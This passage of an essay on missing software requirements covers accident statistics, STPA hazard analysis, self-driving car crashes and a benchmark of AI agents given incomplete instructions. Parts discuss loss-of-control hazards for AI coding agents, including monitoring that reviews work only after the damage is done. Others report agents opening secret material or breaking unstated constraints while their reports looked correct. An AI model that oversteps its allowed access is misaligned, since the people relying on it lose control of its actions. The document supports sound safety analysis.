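Disagreements about how to label incidents are not large enough to support the claim of over 90%. For the claim to hold, at least 50 of Prokop's 55 incidents would have to involve missing code, so at least 28 of the 33 "no" answers would have to be wrong. HSE would have to have misjudged at least 16 of the 19 incidents it attributed primarily to something else.

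Leveson's "most" is harder to rule out. Another six incidents in Prokop's table, or three in HSE's, would produce a majority. Leveson was also writing about all errors in the requirements specification, including wrong requirements as well as missing ones. A figure somewhat above half would not be surprising with that broader definition and a sample of serious accidents.

There is less support for the narrower claim that a needed requirement was missing from every document. Lutz and Mikulski come closest to measuring this, and their figures range from about a tenth of anomaly reports to a quarter of those that led to new flight software. This is still a large share for one cause, particularly in organisations that put much effort into writing requirements.

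Missing requirements account for a larger share in accident studies than in counts of bug reports, for at least two possible reasons. One is that testing against a specification removes many coding errors but leaves omissions, so omissions should make up more of the errors that remain once a system is in use. Lutz's comparison of dangerous errors with the rest is also consistent with a real difference. The other possible reason is that people look harder for a deeper explanation after an accident, and hindsight makes a missing requirement easy to find. The JPL figures only slightly support the idea that testing raises the share of omissions. Missing requirements were involved in 21% of flight-software changes in testing and 25% in flight, but the two samples came from different spacecraft, and the flight sample included only critical reports.

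A better count would include only accidents where no document written beforehand contained the necessary requirement, which would exclude Mars Climate Orbiter. Some official accident reports contain too little about the software's development for anyone to check whether the requirement was written down.

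## Methods for finding requirements that nobody wrote down

A useful method finds missing requirements before an accident makes them easy to find. Engineers can check a specification against a list of questions, work out how each command in a system could cause harm, or run the software in conditions the specification does not describe.

### Completeness checks for control software

Control software reads sensors and sends commands to machinery such as aircraft or chemical plants. *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) sets out criteria for finding errors in specifications for this kind of software. The criteria concern only behaviour observable from outside the software, so engineers can apply them before anyone writes code.

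An earlier report, *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989), explains the logic. Each requirement pairs a condition with an output, and at least one of the conditions must be true in every possible situation. For example, a specification that gives a response to a reading above 5 also needs one for a reading of 5 or below and another for when no reading arrives. An engineer can notice that either response is missing without knowing what the reading measures.

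This test depends on how much detail the conditions contain. If none of them mentions time, nothing prompts the engineer to ask about a late reading. The criteria therefore list assumptions that a specification should always include. Robyn Lutz, who also counted the Voyager and Galileo errors, rewrote them as 16 plain-English questions in Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues' *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*. Here are five of them in substance, with examples from Jaffe and Leveson:

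- What happens if a value is outside the expected range? The American designers of an air traffic control program had not allowed for zero longitude. When Britain reused the program, the computer folded its map of the country in two at Greenwich.
- What happens if an expected input does not arrive? A rule such as "if there is no input for 10 seconds, sound the alarm" is incomplete, because it leaves open when the 10 seconds begin.
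- What are the earliest and latest times at which an input is valid? During a test on a B-1A bomber, someone pressed the switch to close the weapons bay door while a mechanical block held it open. Hours later, maintenance staff removed the block and the door closed unexpectedly. Engineers then put a time limit on all commands.
- Can events from before start-up affect the software afterwards? At a chemical plant, staff took a computer offline while it was counting the turns of a pump. It later resumed from the old count, and too much material went into the reactor.
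- Does the software compare the effects of its commands with the effects it should expect? A steel furnace ran at full power because a broken thermometer showed zero degrees. It should have reached its working temperature within an hour, but the software did not check that the reading was rising. After four hours the furnace had burned itself out.

The question about valid times might have saved Mars Polar Lander, whose software acted on a touchdown reading that was a minute old.

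But these checks can't show that a response is the right one. At Warsaw, the A320's spoiler rule gave a definite result for every combination of strut load and wheel speed, so it would have passed. Ariane 5's guidance units also had a specified response to any exception, which was to shut down.

The checks can't find every missing function either. In Jaffe and Leveson's example, an autopilot may or may not be meant to control the throttle, so an engineer would have to know the autopilot's purpose to tell whether that function was missing. But one output sometimes suggests another. If software must warn an air traffic controller that an aircraft is too low, it probably also needs to report when the aircraft is back at a safe height.

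In *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*, Lutz, Helmer and colleagues tried an expanded checklist on cockpit display software that was still at the requirements stage. They applied 28 of its 46 items to one component and five to a more complicated one. Modelling the requirements and working through the checklist raised 34 issues. Updated documents resolved 11, and nine were still open, including an unstated requirement to show an icon again once an error had cleared. Another eight had answers in the design or in the requirements for other software, and six were the analysts' own mistakes. The documents therefore needed to settle 20 of the 34 issues. The trial does not show how many gaps the checklist missed.

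### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the harm people want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas designed it to cover accidents in which no component fails. One example in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) involves a rental company that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries in Washington state, the ferries' motion set off the devices, and drivers could not get the cars off until tow trucks arrived.

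The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses that people will not accept, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control loops. These show who or what gives each command, what receives it, and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each command could cause harm if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
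4. Work out what could lead to each harmful command. The controller (the person or program giving commands) might have wrong information, or might draw a wrong conclusion from correct information. Analysts also look for reasons why a correct command might not take effect.

Each harmful command from the third step becomes a requirement that prevents it. Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* gives the example of a chemical reactor that is dangerous if it contains catalyst while no cooling water is flowing. Opening the catalyst valve while the water valve is closed would create that hazard, so the requirement is that the water valve be fully open before the catalyst valve opens.

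### Working through an agent that may delete files

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to keep a shared drive from filling up, and lets it delete files. The company wants to avoid two losses: employees permanently losing work they need, and the drive filling up so that nobody can save anything. The agent sends delete commands to a file server, which returns a list of files with their sizes and last-used dates. An employee gives the agent instructions and can tell it to stop.

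| Delete command | How it could cause harm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Temporary files fill the drive, and employees can't save their work | When free space falls below 10%, the agent must delete files on an approved list, or alert an administrator if there are none |
| Given | The agent deletes the only copy of the annual accounts | The server must refuse to delete a file that has no verified backup |
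| Too early | The agent deletes a file before it has finished copying it to the archive | The agent must confirm that the archive copy is complete and readable before it deletes the original |
| Too late | The agent lists unused files on Monday and deletes them on Tuesday, after someone has started editing one | The server must refuse to delete a file that has changed since the agent listed it |
| Stops too soon | The agent deletes half of a set of linked files, and the rest no longer open | The server must delete a linked set completely or not at all |
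| Lasts too long | An employee cancels the job, but hundreds of deletions are still waiting | The server must discard all waiting deletions as soon as an employee cancels |

The "too late" row describes the kind of mistake that occurred in the AWS outage, when an enactor checked a plan's age once and applied the plan much later.

The fourth step is to ask why the agent might delete the accounts. It might have the correct date of last use but treat an old date as proof that nobody needs the file. Or the date might be wrong, because some servers don't record every time someone reads a file. Both explanations involve the domain assumption that the date of last use shows whether people still need a file. Once someone writes this assumption down, an accountant can point out that the company opens some files only once a year.

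The table covers only one command and two losses. If the agent copied files to an archive that more people could read, it might expose confidential documents. The analysts would miss this unless they had also considered the copy command and listed disclosure as a loss.

An AI agent may also fail to follow a correctly written requirement. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that a separate program check each action before it happens. In the paper's example, an agent moves a work meeting because the user has a medical appointment, then reveals the appointment in an email to a colleague. An adapted version of STPA produces the requirement that such emails leave out private information unless the user authorises it. The paper turns this requirement into a rule that a program can enforce by blocking the email tool from receiving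 any private data marked as not to be shared with the recipient.

They built a formal model of the design and had a program search it for sequences of steps that would leak private data. The program found leaks when the rules were left out and none when they were included, up to the maximum sequence length it searched. The protection still depends on correct labels, because the rule will not stop the email if the appointment has no "private" label. The file server has a similar limitation, since it can check whether a backup exists but not whether anyone needs the file.

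### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that, in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. The older methods mostly focus on failures. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while failure modes and effects analysis works forwards from the failure of each part.

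Failure-based methods are a poor fit for Mars Polar Lander, where the sensors behaved as the engineers' tests had shown they would. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) starts with the harmful command, shutting down the engines while the lander is in the air. Thomas then supposes that the sensors correctly show the lander in the air and looks for a rule that would still prevent the shutdown. The resulting requirement is that the software must not stop the engines without an active landing signal. According to Thomas, the project's safety assessment relied on failure-based methods and missed this requirement.

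Thomas already knew how the lander was probably lost, so the example shows that STPA can lead to the right requirement but not that it would have done so in 1998. A fairer test is to give analysts a system that has had an accident without telling them about the accident. Leveson and Thomas report that in some such cases only STPA found the cause. This is the best evidence for the method, but they give no counts, and they have an interest in the result because they developed the method. Thomas acknowledges that a stricter version of the fourth step has more rules and takes longer to teach.

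*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google concluded that the same analysis, done at the start, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That would be well worth the time, although hindsight may have made the incidents look easier to prevent.

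### STPA applied to frontier AI

The safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish mention workshops and discussions with experts, but Mylius found that none describes a systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius concludes that STPA could find causes that less structured analysis misses, and recommends using it alongside tests of what models can do.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to an AI coding agent inside an imaginary AI company based on public documents. One harmful command it identified was a shutdown order given after the agent had already done damage. This could easily happen, because both Anthropic and OpenAI had described monitoring that reviewed an agent's work after a session ended. By then, the company might already have added the agent's code to its own. The company therefore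 needs both a shutdown command and a requirement for how quickly a warning must lead to a shutdown.

The researchers also used two related methods. With the first, they checked early descriptions of a system for missing responsibilities and found that a named role had authority to expand the use of a model, but none had authority to reduce it. With the second, they examined how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. They found that when a company upgrades its model, the monitoring may still be adjusted to the old one. STPA could miss this kind of problem if analysts assume that the system stays as they have drawn it.

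Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to show whether these hazards occur in practice. They also warn that other analysts might find different hazards. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and this may have affected what they considered.

AI tools that carry out hazard analysis can introduce hazards of their own, so *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to them. The hazards included an unlogged call to the language model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. The analysis produced 29 principles for such a tool, each tied to a specific check in its code.

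### Off-nominal testing

Programmers usually base tests on the requirements or on the existing code. Prokop argues that neither kind of test can reveal missing code. Tests can run every existing line and still not show that something was left out. Prokop recommends random inputs, realistic tests on the actual hardware, and off-nominal testing, which uses faults, bad inputs and abnormal situations.

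Random inputs are useful because they don't depend on the designers' assumptions. For example, a random value in the 21st field would almost certainly not have been a wildcard, so it could have exposed CrowdStrike's fault. The tester still needs a way to recognise a wrong result. A crash is obvious, but detecting other errors requires a general rule, such as the rule in Tang and colleagues' cross-testing that valid data should come back unchanged.

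Random tests can easily miss a failure that needs an unusual combination of events, such as the delays in the AWS outage. Coverage-driven verification is meant to reduce this problem by recording which kinds of situations the tests have reached.

Realistic tests can expose a fault that nobody has thought of. Testers could have found the F-22's date-line problem or Ariane 5's overflow just by rehearsing the vehicle's planned flight.

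Testing real hardware can also reveal facts missing from the specification, as the leg test did with Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signals. But engineers still have to choose which faults to simulate. For the lander, they simulated a sensor that was stuck on but not one that came on briefly. Hand-picked off-nominal tests depend on engineers' imagination, much as requirements do.

### Safe defaults for situations nobody listed

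None of these methods can show that it has found every missing requirement. Jaffe and Leveson accept that nobody can be sure of finding every missing output by examining the software requirements alone. Carlucci and colleagues describe their results as exploratory rather than exhaustive. Tests are also limited to the situations that occur in them. Better methods would leave fewer omissions, but the limitation would remain if, as Jackson argued, general statements about the physical world may have unlimited exceptions.

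Engineers can design a system to do something safe in any situation they have not listed, which a specification can express as a single requirement beginning with "otherwise". Jaffe and Leveson point out that as few as two requirements can cover every situation, so it is easy to make a specification complete in form. It is harder to choose an action that is safe in all the remaining cases. They cite an Australian bank that reportedly lost a great deal of money because it had no requirement for an overload. When the central computer could not keep up, the cash machines paid out whether or not customers had enough in their accounts.

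NASA's software engineering handbook requires safety-critical software to be able to put the system into a safe state and to respond to abnormal conditions quickly enough to prevent a hazardous event. Carlucci and colleagues write similar fallback rules for AI, the main one being that safeguards must match a model's abilities. If they don't, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

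The file-deletion agent could move files to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them. Employees could then recover a file even if the agent removed it for a reason nobody had foreseen. The files would still take up space, so the company would need more storage. Another option, which Doshi and colleagues suggest, is to block dangerous actions, allow safe ones and ask the user about the rest. They warn that people who receive too many confirmation requests stop paying attention to them.

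Some systems have no action that is always safe. An aircraft in flight can't just stop, as a file-deletion agent usually can. Keeping the A320's spoilers locked was safe in the air but dangerous on the runway. Ariane 5's default of shutting down a guidance unit was safe only if the other unit was still working. Prokop recommends backups such as manual control, a separate safety monitor or different software. Backup software written from the same requirements may have the same gap, so Prokop advises writing separate requirements for it.

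A default also only helps if the system detects that something is wrong. In 85% of the incidents Prokop studied, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping. A timer can detect that a program has stopped, but a wrong command may look normal. Mars Polar Lander's software received a false touchdown reading from a sensor that had passed its check, so an "otherwise" rule would not have applied.

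A stricter default is to carry out a dangerous command only when current evidence shows that it is safe. Under this rule, the lander's engines would have kept running until a current sensor reading showed a landing, and the engineers would not have needed to know about the false signals. But if the sensors had failed at the real touchdown, the engines would have stayed on and might have overturned the lander.

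## Self-driving cars in situations their designers had not described

A self-driving car has no action that is safe in every situation. Stopping protects people in front of the car but can block an ambulance. Pulling over clears the road but can badly injure someone trapped underneath. The right choice depends on what is happening around the car, and its designers can't list everything that might happen on a public road.

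### What the written part covers

Engineers can't write a rule that picks out every pedestrian in a camera image, so they train software on recorded examples to recognise people and vehicles and predict where they will go. They can still write a requirement that the car recognise pedestrians, but whether it recognises a particular one depends partly on the examples, and nobody can find gaps in the examples by reading a document.

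The written part of a self-driving car's specification includes its operational design domain, the conditions in which the developers intend the car to work. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), federal policy expects the domain to include a speed range, types of road, a geographic area and environmental conditions. Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, drove themselves only on mapped routes and at no more than 45 mph. Uber excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed testing at night.

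Such a domain describes where and when a car may drive, but not what other people may do there. A company can narrow the domain when it discovers a problem. In 2026 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled software that might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. This is a reasonable response to floods, because a company can check the weather before it sends cars out, but it can't rule out people stepping into the road by choosing different city streets.

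An unusual event inside the domain can cause trouble because the designers did not plan for it, or because they did but the software misidentifies it. Trouble can also arise when two conditions occur together that the designers planned for only separately.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo, driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator behind the wheel. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her:

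| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
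| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car had enough time to stop, but the way its software predicted paths kept it from using that time well. The software assigned each object a likely goal based on its class, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the class changed. Herzberg's class changed so often that the software kept discarding the positions that showed she was walking across the road.

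The NTSB says the software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian because its design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. The agency's more detailed description qualifies this slightly. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that they would cross if it continuously classed them as pedestrians and measured their speed. Herzberg's crossing was therefore a situation the design had not listed, and the software also misperceived it.

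By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected an emergency, which Uber defined as any situation that required harder braking than the limit it had set for the software. The software then waited one second before braking, without alerting the operator, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, it would brake to the limit only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and most of its drop in speed came from already slowing for a turn.

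Uber's engineers had chosen these rules, so they were not omissions. They had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated its braking system against 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

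Both decisions depended on the domain assumption that the operator was watching the road. Uber's procedures required this, and told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot over the brake. But the operator was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Following Uber's written rule would therefore probably have saved Herzberg, so this crash is weaker evidence that systems fail where requirements were never written down than the missing provision for jaywalkers suggests. The NTSB also blamed Uber for doing too little about inattention, which is a typical effect of supervising an automated system.

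Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as possible even when a collision is unavoidable. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber had already studied this crash in detail when it made that calculation, so the result shows little about how the software would handle another situation its designers had not described.

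### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, ran taxis in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of them ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled a timeline from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. Counting from the moment the taxi hit her, the main events were:

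1. At 7.9 seconds before impact, the woman stepped into a crosswalk against the signal. The taxi was accelerating towards her from a traffic light. It continued to accelerate because a learned model predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, which she was.
2. She stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there at 2.9 seconds. The taxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but it did not consider that they might collide.
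3. At 0.78 seconds, the collision with the Nissan had thrown her into the taxi's lane. The taxi could still have avoided her by braking at once, but it sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.
4. The taxi's front wheel ran over her, and the taxi came to a stop 1.78 seconds after impact. It began to move again a twentieth of a second later.
5. It dragged her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph. The software then detected that a wheel was slipping and brought the taxi to a halt, without recognising that a person was underneath.

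The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose whether to pull over or stay put after a collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly registered this impact as a side collision, so it pulled over. Cruise adds that a map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

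The design included staying put as a response, so it covered the dragging, but the software misperceived the situation. The events before the dragging were closer to a situation the design didn't cover, since the software made no provision for one road user knocking another into the taxi's path. Cruise employees used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the software could have tracked the woman through the first collision. Koopman replies that some human drivers would have braked or swerved when they saw what was happening in the next lane.

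Koopman also objects to the rule itself. Just after a collision, the car's own body may hide a person from its sensors, so the software must respond when its information is worst. Koopman would keep the car still until the software has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who might be underneath, and would have it wait briefly for remote staff. That might well have prevented the dragging, since remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, while the taxi was still moving.

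A written rule may have covered the taxi's approach to the crosswalk too. California requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Koopman considers the acceleration a potential violation, though the rule's wording is somewhat open to interpretation. He does not calculate whether a slower approach would have prevented the crash. The acceleration may not have been an isolated lapse, because NHTSA had found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

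Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and said that a car running the corrected version would have remained stationary. It said the fault could arise when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car. Koopman, citing remote staff who saw the video, writes that the woman was at least partly on the Cruise car's bonnet before it ran over her. The difference matters because a fix for people lying on the ground might not cover someone who falls from the bonnet.

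### Waymo in a power cut, December 2025

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to pull over quickly because people had criticised them for stopping and blocking traffic. Waymo's cars blocked traffic in this way on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

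The designers had planned for traffic lights that lose power. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. A car sometimes also asks remote staff to confirm that its plan is safe. That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, but so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

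Waymo's designers had planned for each part of this situation but not for the combination. The cars had a rule for traffic lights that had lost power and a procedure for asking for help, and both had worked in smaller power cuts. But the procedure would work only if few cars needed help at once, and many need it when the same event affects every light in a district. Ariane 5's backup guidance unit was no help for a similar reason, because the same fault disabled both it and the main unit.

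Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noticed that stopped robotaxis were also blocking each other, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. He suggests this is difficult if a company treats each car as independent. Waymo has not published how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited, so it is unclear whether more staff would have solved the problem.

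Waymo paused its service during the power cut and directed its cars to pull over and park. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and if it reduces them, people will catch fewer of the software's mistakes.

### Waymo and school buses

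American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a bus when these signals are in use, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The situation is common and the law is explicit, yet from September 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past.

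Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new release, the software might classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it move off. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, just as the assumptions behind several cloud outages had earlier caused no trouble.

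Each rule makes sense by itself, but the software did not give the duty to stay stopped clear priority over the duty to keep out of the way. The law had already set that priority in writing, so these failures count against the claim that software breaks where requirements were never written down. Waymo's internal specifications are not public, but they may have left out the order of priority, as Mars Polar Lander's software requirements left out the altitude rule.

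Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and announced a recall in December, but its cars kept illegally passing school buses. The Austin school district had counted 20 violations by 1 December, whereas Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had reported, so there was probably more than one cause. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in early December, but two or three more violations followed.

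One of the later violations resulted instead from a human misperception, during a check meant to make the car safer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about an empty Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

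On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

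### How rare these failures are

Waymo told CBS News in December 2025 that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, and a twelfth as many that injured pedestrians. A city that banned the cars because of the failures described here might therefore end up with more injuries. But an overall crash rate can't show whether a car handles a particular rare situation well, because a car could be much safer than a person in ordinary traffic and still be worse beside a school bus.

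The school bus figures are harder to interpret because a fair comparison would need the number of times Waymo cars and human drivers met a stopped bus in Austin. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reports that Waymo cars committed 24 of the more than 7,000 violations in the district, or about 0.3%. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week nationally, that none of these violations led to a collision, and that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, but it gives no violation rate to support the last claim.

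A school district police officer said that about 98% of the drivers cited in the first half of the school year were not cited again. The comparison with Waymo is somewhat unfair, because Waymo owns many cars and so has many more chances to be cited again. But the cars run the same software, so Waymo could in principle correct all of them after one violation, and it had not managed to do so by January.

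Such faults are hard to find in advance because they can take millions of miles to appear. Cruise calculated that its post-collision fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to Cruise (2024), its cars had driven more than five million miles in total and had not injured a pedestrian before. That distance is about half the shorter interval, so ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the fault. Uber's test cars had likewise covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Simulation can test software in rare situations without waiting for them to occur, but only in kinds of situations that someone has defined.

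A rare fault also causes collisions more often as a fleet grows. NHTSA said in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, a fault as rare as Cruise's would cause between one and ten such collisions a year.

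## AI agents given incomplete instructions

A programmer who notices a gap in a specification can ask about it before writing the code, but a language model can fill it with a guess and finish the program within seconds. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, point out that this removes the stages at which people used to notice and settle unclear requirements. A guess can do more damage when the model is part of an AI agent, which acts through tools such as email, payment services and file systems, because some of its actions are hard to undo.

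### Underspecified and ambiguous instructions

An instruction is underspecified if, even in context, it leaves unclear which of several actions the user wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it or ask what to do. In the example, the agent pays it, although the user never told it to pay.

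An incomplete instruction is a different problem from a clear instruction that the agent gets wrong. If a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and it sends him $30 instead, the agent has failed to follow a complete instruction, which is closer to an implementation error.

An instruction is ambiguous when its wording has more than one meaning, though context often settles which one is meant. "Meet me at the bank" is ambiguous, but it is not underspecified in a town with one bank and no river. "Send Daniel the report" has a plain meaning but is underspecified if the folder contains three reports. Some researchers instead count ambiguous instructions as a form of underspecification.

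### How AM-Bench removes information

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured what agents do when part of an instruction is unclear or absent. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, such as setting permissions on a shared directory and transcribing audio. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, which obscure or omit one of three kinds of information:

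- **Goal**, or what the agent should produce. In one task, the complete instruction asks for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal only says where the file is.
- **Context**, such as which data and tools to use. For a sales report, the complete instruction identifies the authoritative data and shows how to submit the result. The ambiguous version tells the agent to work out the right source, and the version with missing context also omits how to submit the report.
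- **Constraints**, or what the agent must not do. In a scheduling task, the complete instruction forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets". The ambiguous version forbids only material that is clearly secret, and the last version forbids nothing.

The researchers tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. They combined each model with four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with its context and carry out its tool calls. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

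A run counted as complete if the agent took the required steps and produced the required result, and as compliant if the agent broke none of the constraints. The researchers scored every run against the complete task, even if the agent had seen only part of it. Agents that asked questions got no answer. The last column counts tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, as a measure of cost.

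| Instruction | Complete | Compliant | Both | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138 |

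Making the goal ambiguous or leaving it out cut completion by an average of 57.2 percentage points. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because an agent that knows only where a file is can't know that the user wants its lines counted. Stopping may be the right response in that case.

Problems with the context increased token use the most, by an average of about 67,000 per run, probably in part because agents searched through and compared possible sources. The search often failed, since completion fell by 51.3 points, almost as much as it did for problems with the goal.

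Problems with the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance by 73.0.

The models' results with complete instructions poorly predicted their results with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna succeeded most often with complete instructions, but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on average across the incomplete versions.

### Finished work that breaks a rule

When a constraint was missing, agents finished slightly more often than with complete instructions, and every run that finished had broken a constraint. This result matters most because the user may see nothing wrong. If an agent instead produces no report, the user can tell and add what the instruction lacked.

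One task was to write a report on a website's access logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro also opened internal metadata and secret material in one run with an ambiguous constraint, but not in another. The two reports were byte-for-byte identical, so a test that checked only the report would have passed both runs. The difference showed only in the record of the agent's actions.

Hindsight is less of a problem here than in accident investigations, because Huang and colleagues wrote the constraints before they ran the agents. Agents complied with them in 98.7% of runs with complete instructions, and in more than 91% when the goal or the context, rather than the constraints, was unclear or missing. This is good evidence that the missing constraints affected compliance.

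The size of the difference is less certain, because some of the instructions did more than omit a rule. In the scheduling task, the version without a constraint told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Its tool description also offered the validation packet without the other version's warning that the packet exposed protected credentials. A careful person might have opened it too. The fall of 73.0 points therefore probably overstates the effect of omitting a rule alone. The figure doesn't measure how often real instructions lack a rule, because the researchers created every gap on purpose. Deployed agents have also gone beyond limits that nobody had stated to them.

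Huang and colleagues advise users who are short of time to state the constraints first, then the goal, then the context. An agent will probably stop if the goal is missing, which reveals the omission, but it will usually keep working if a constraint is missing. Limits enforced outside the agent also help, as when the file server in the earlier file-deletion example refuses dangerous commands, but somebody still has to think of each limit.

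### Agents that ask too much, too little or badly

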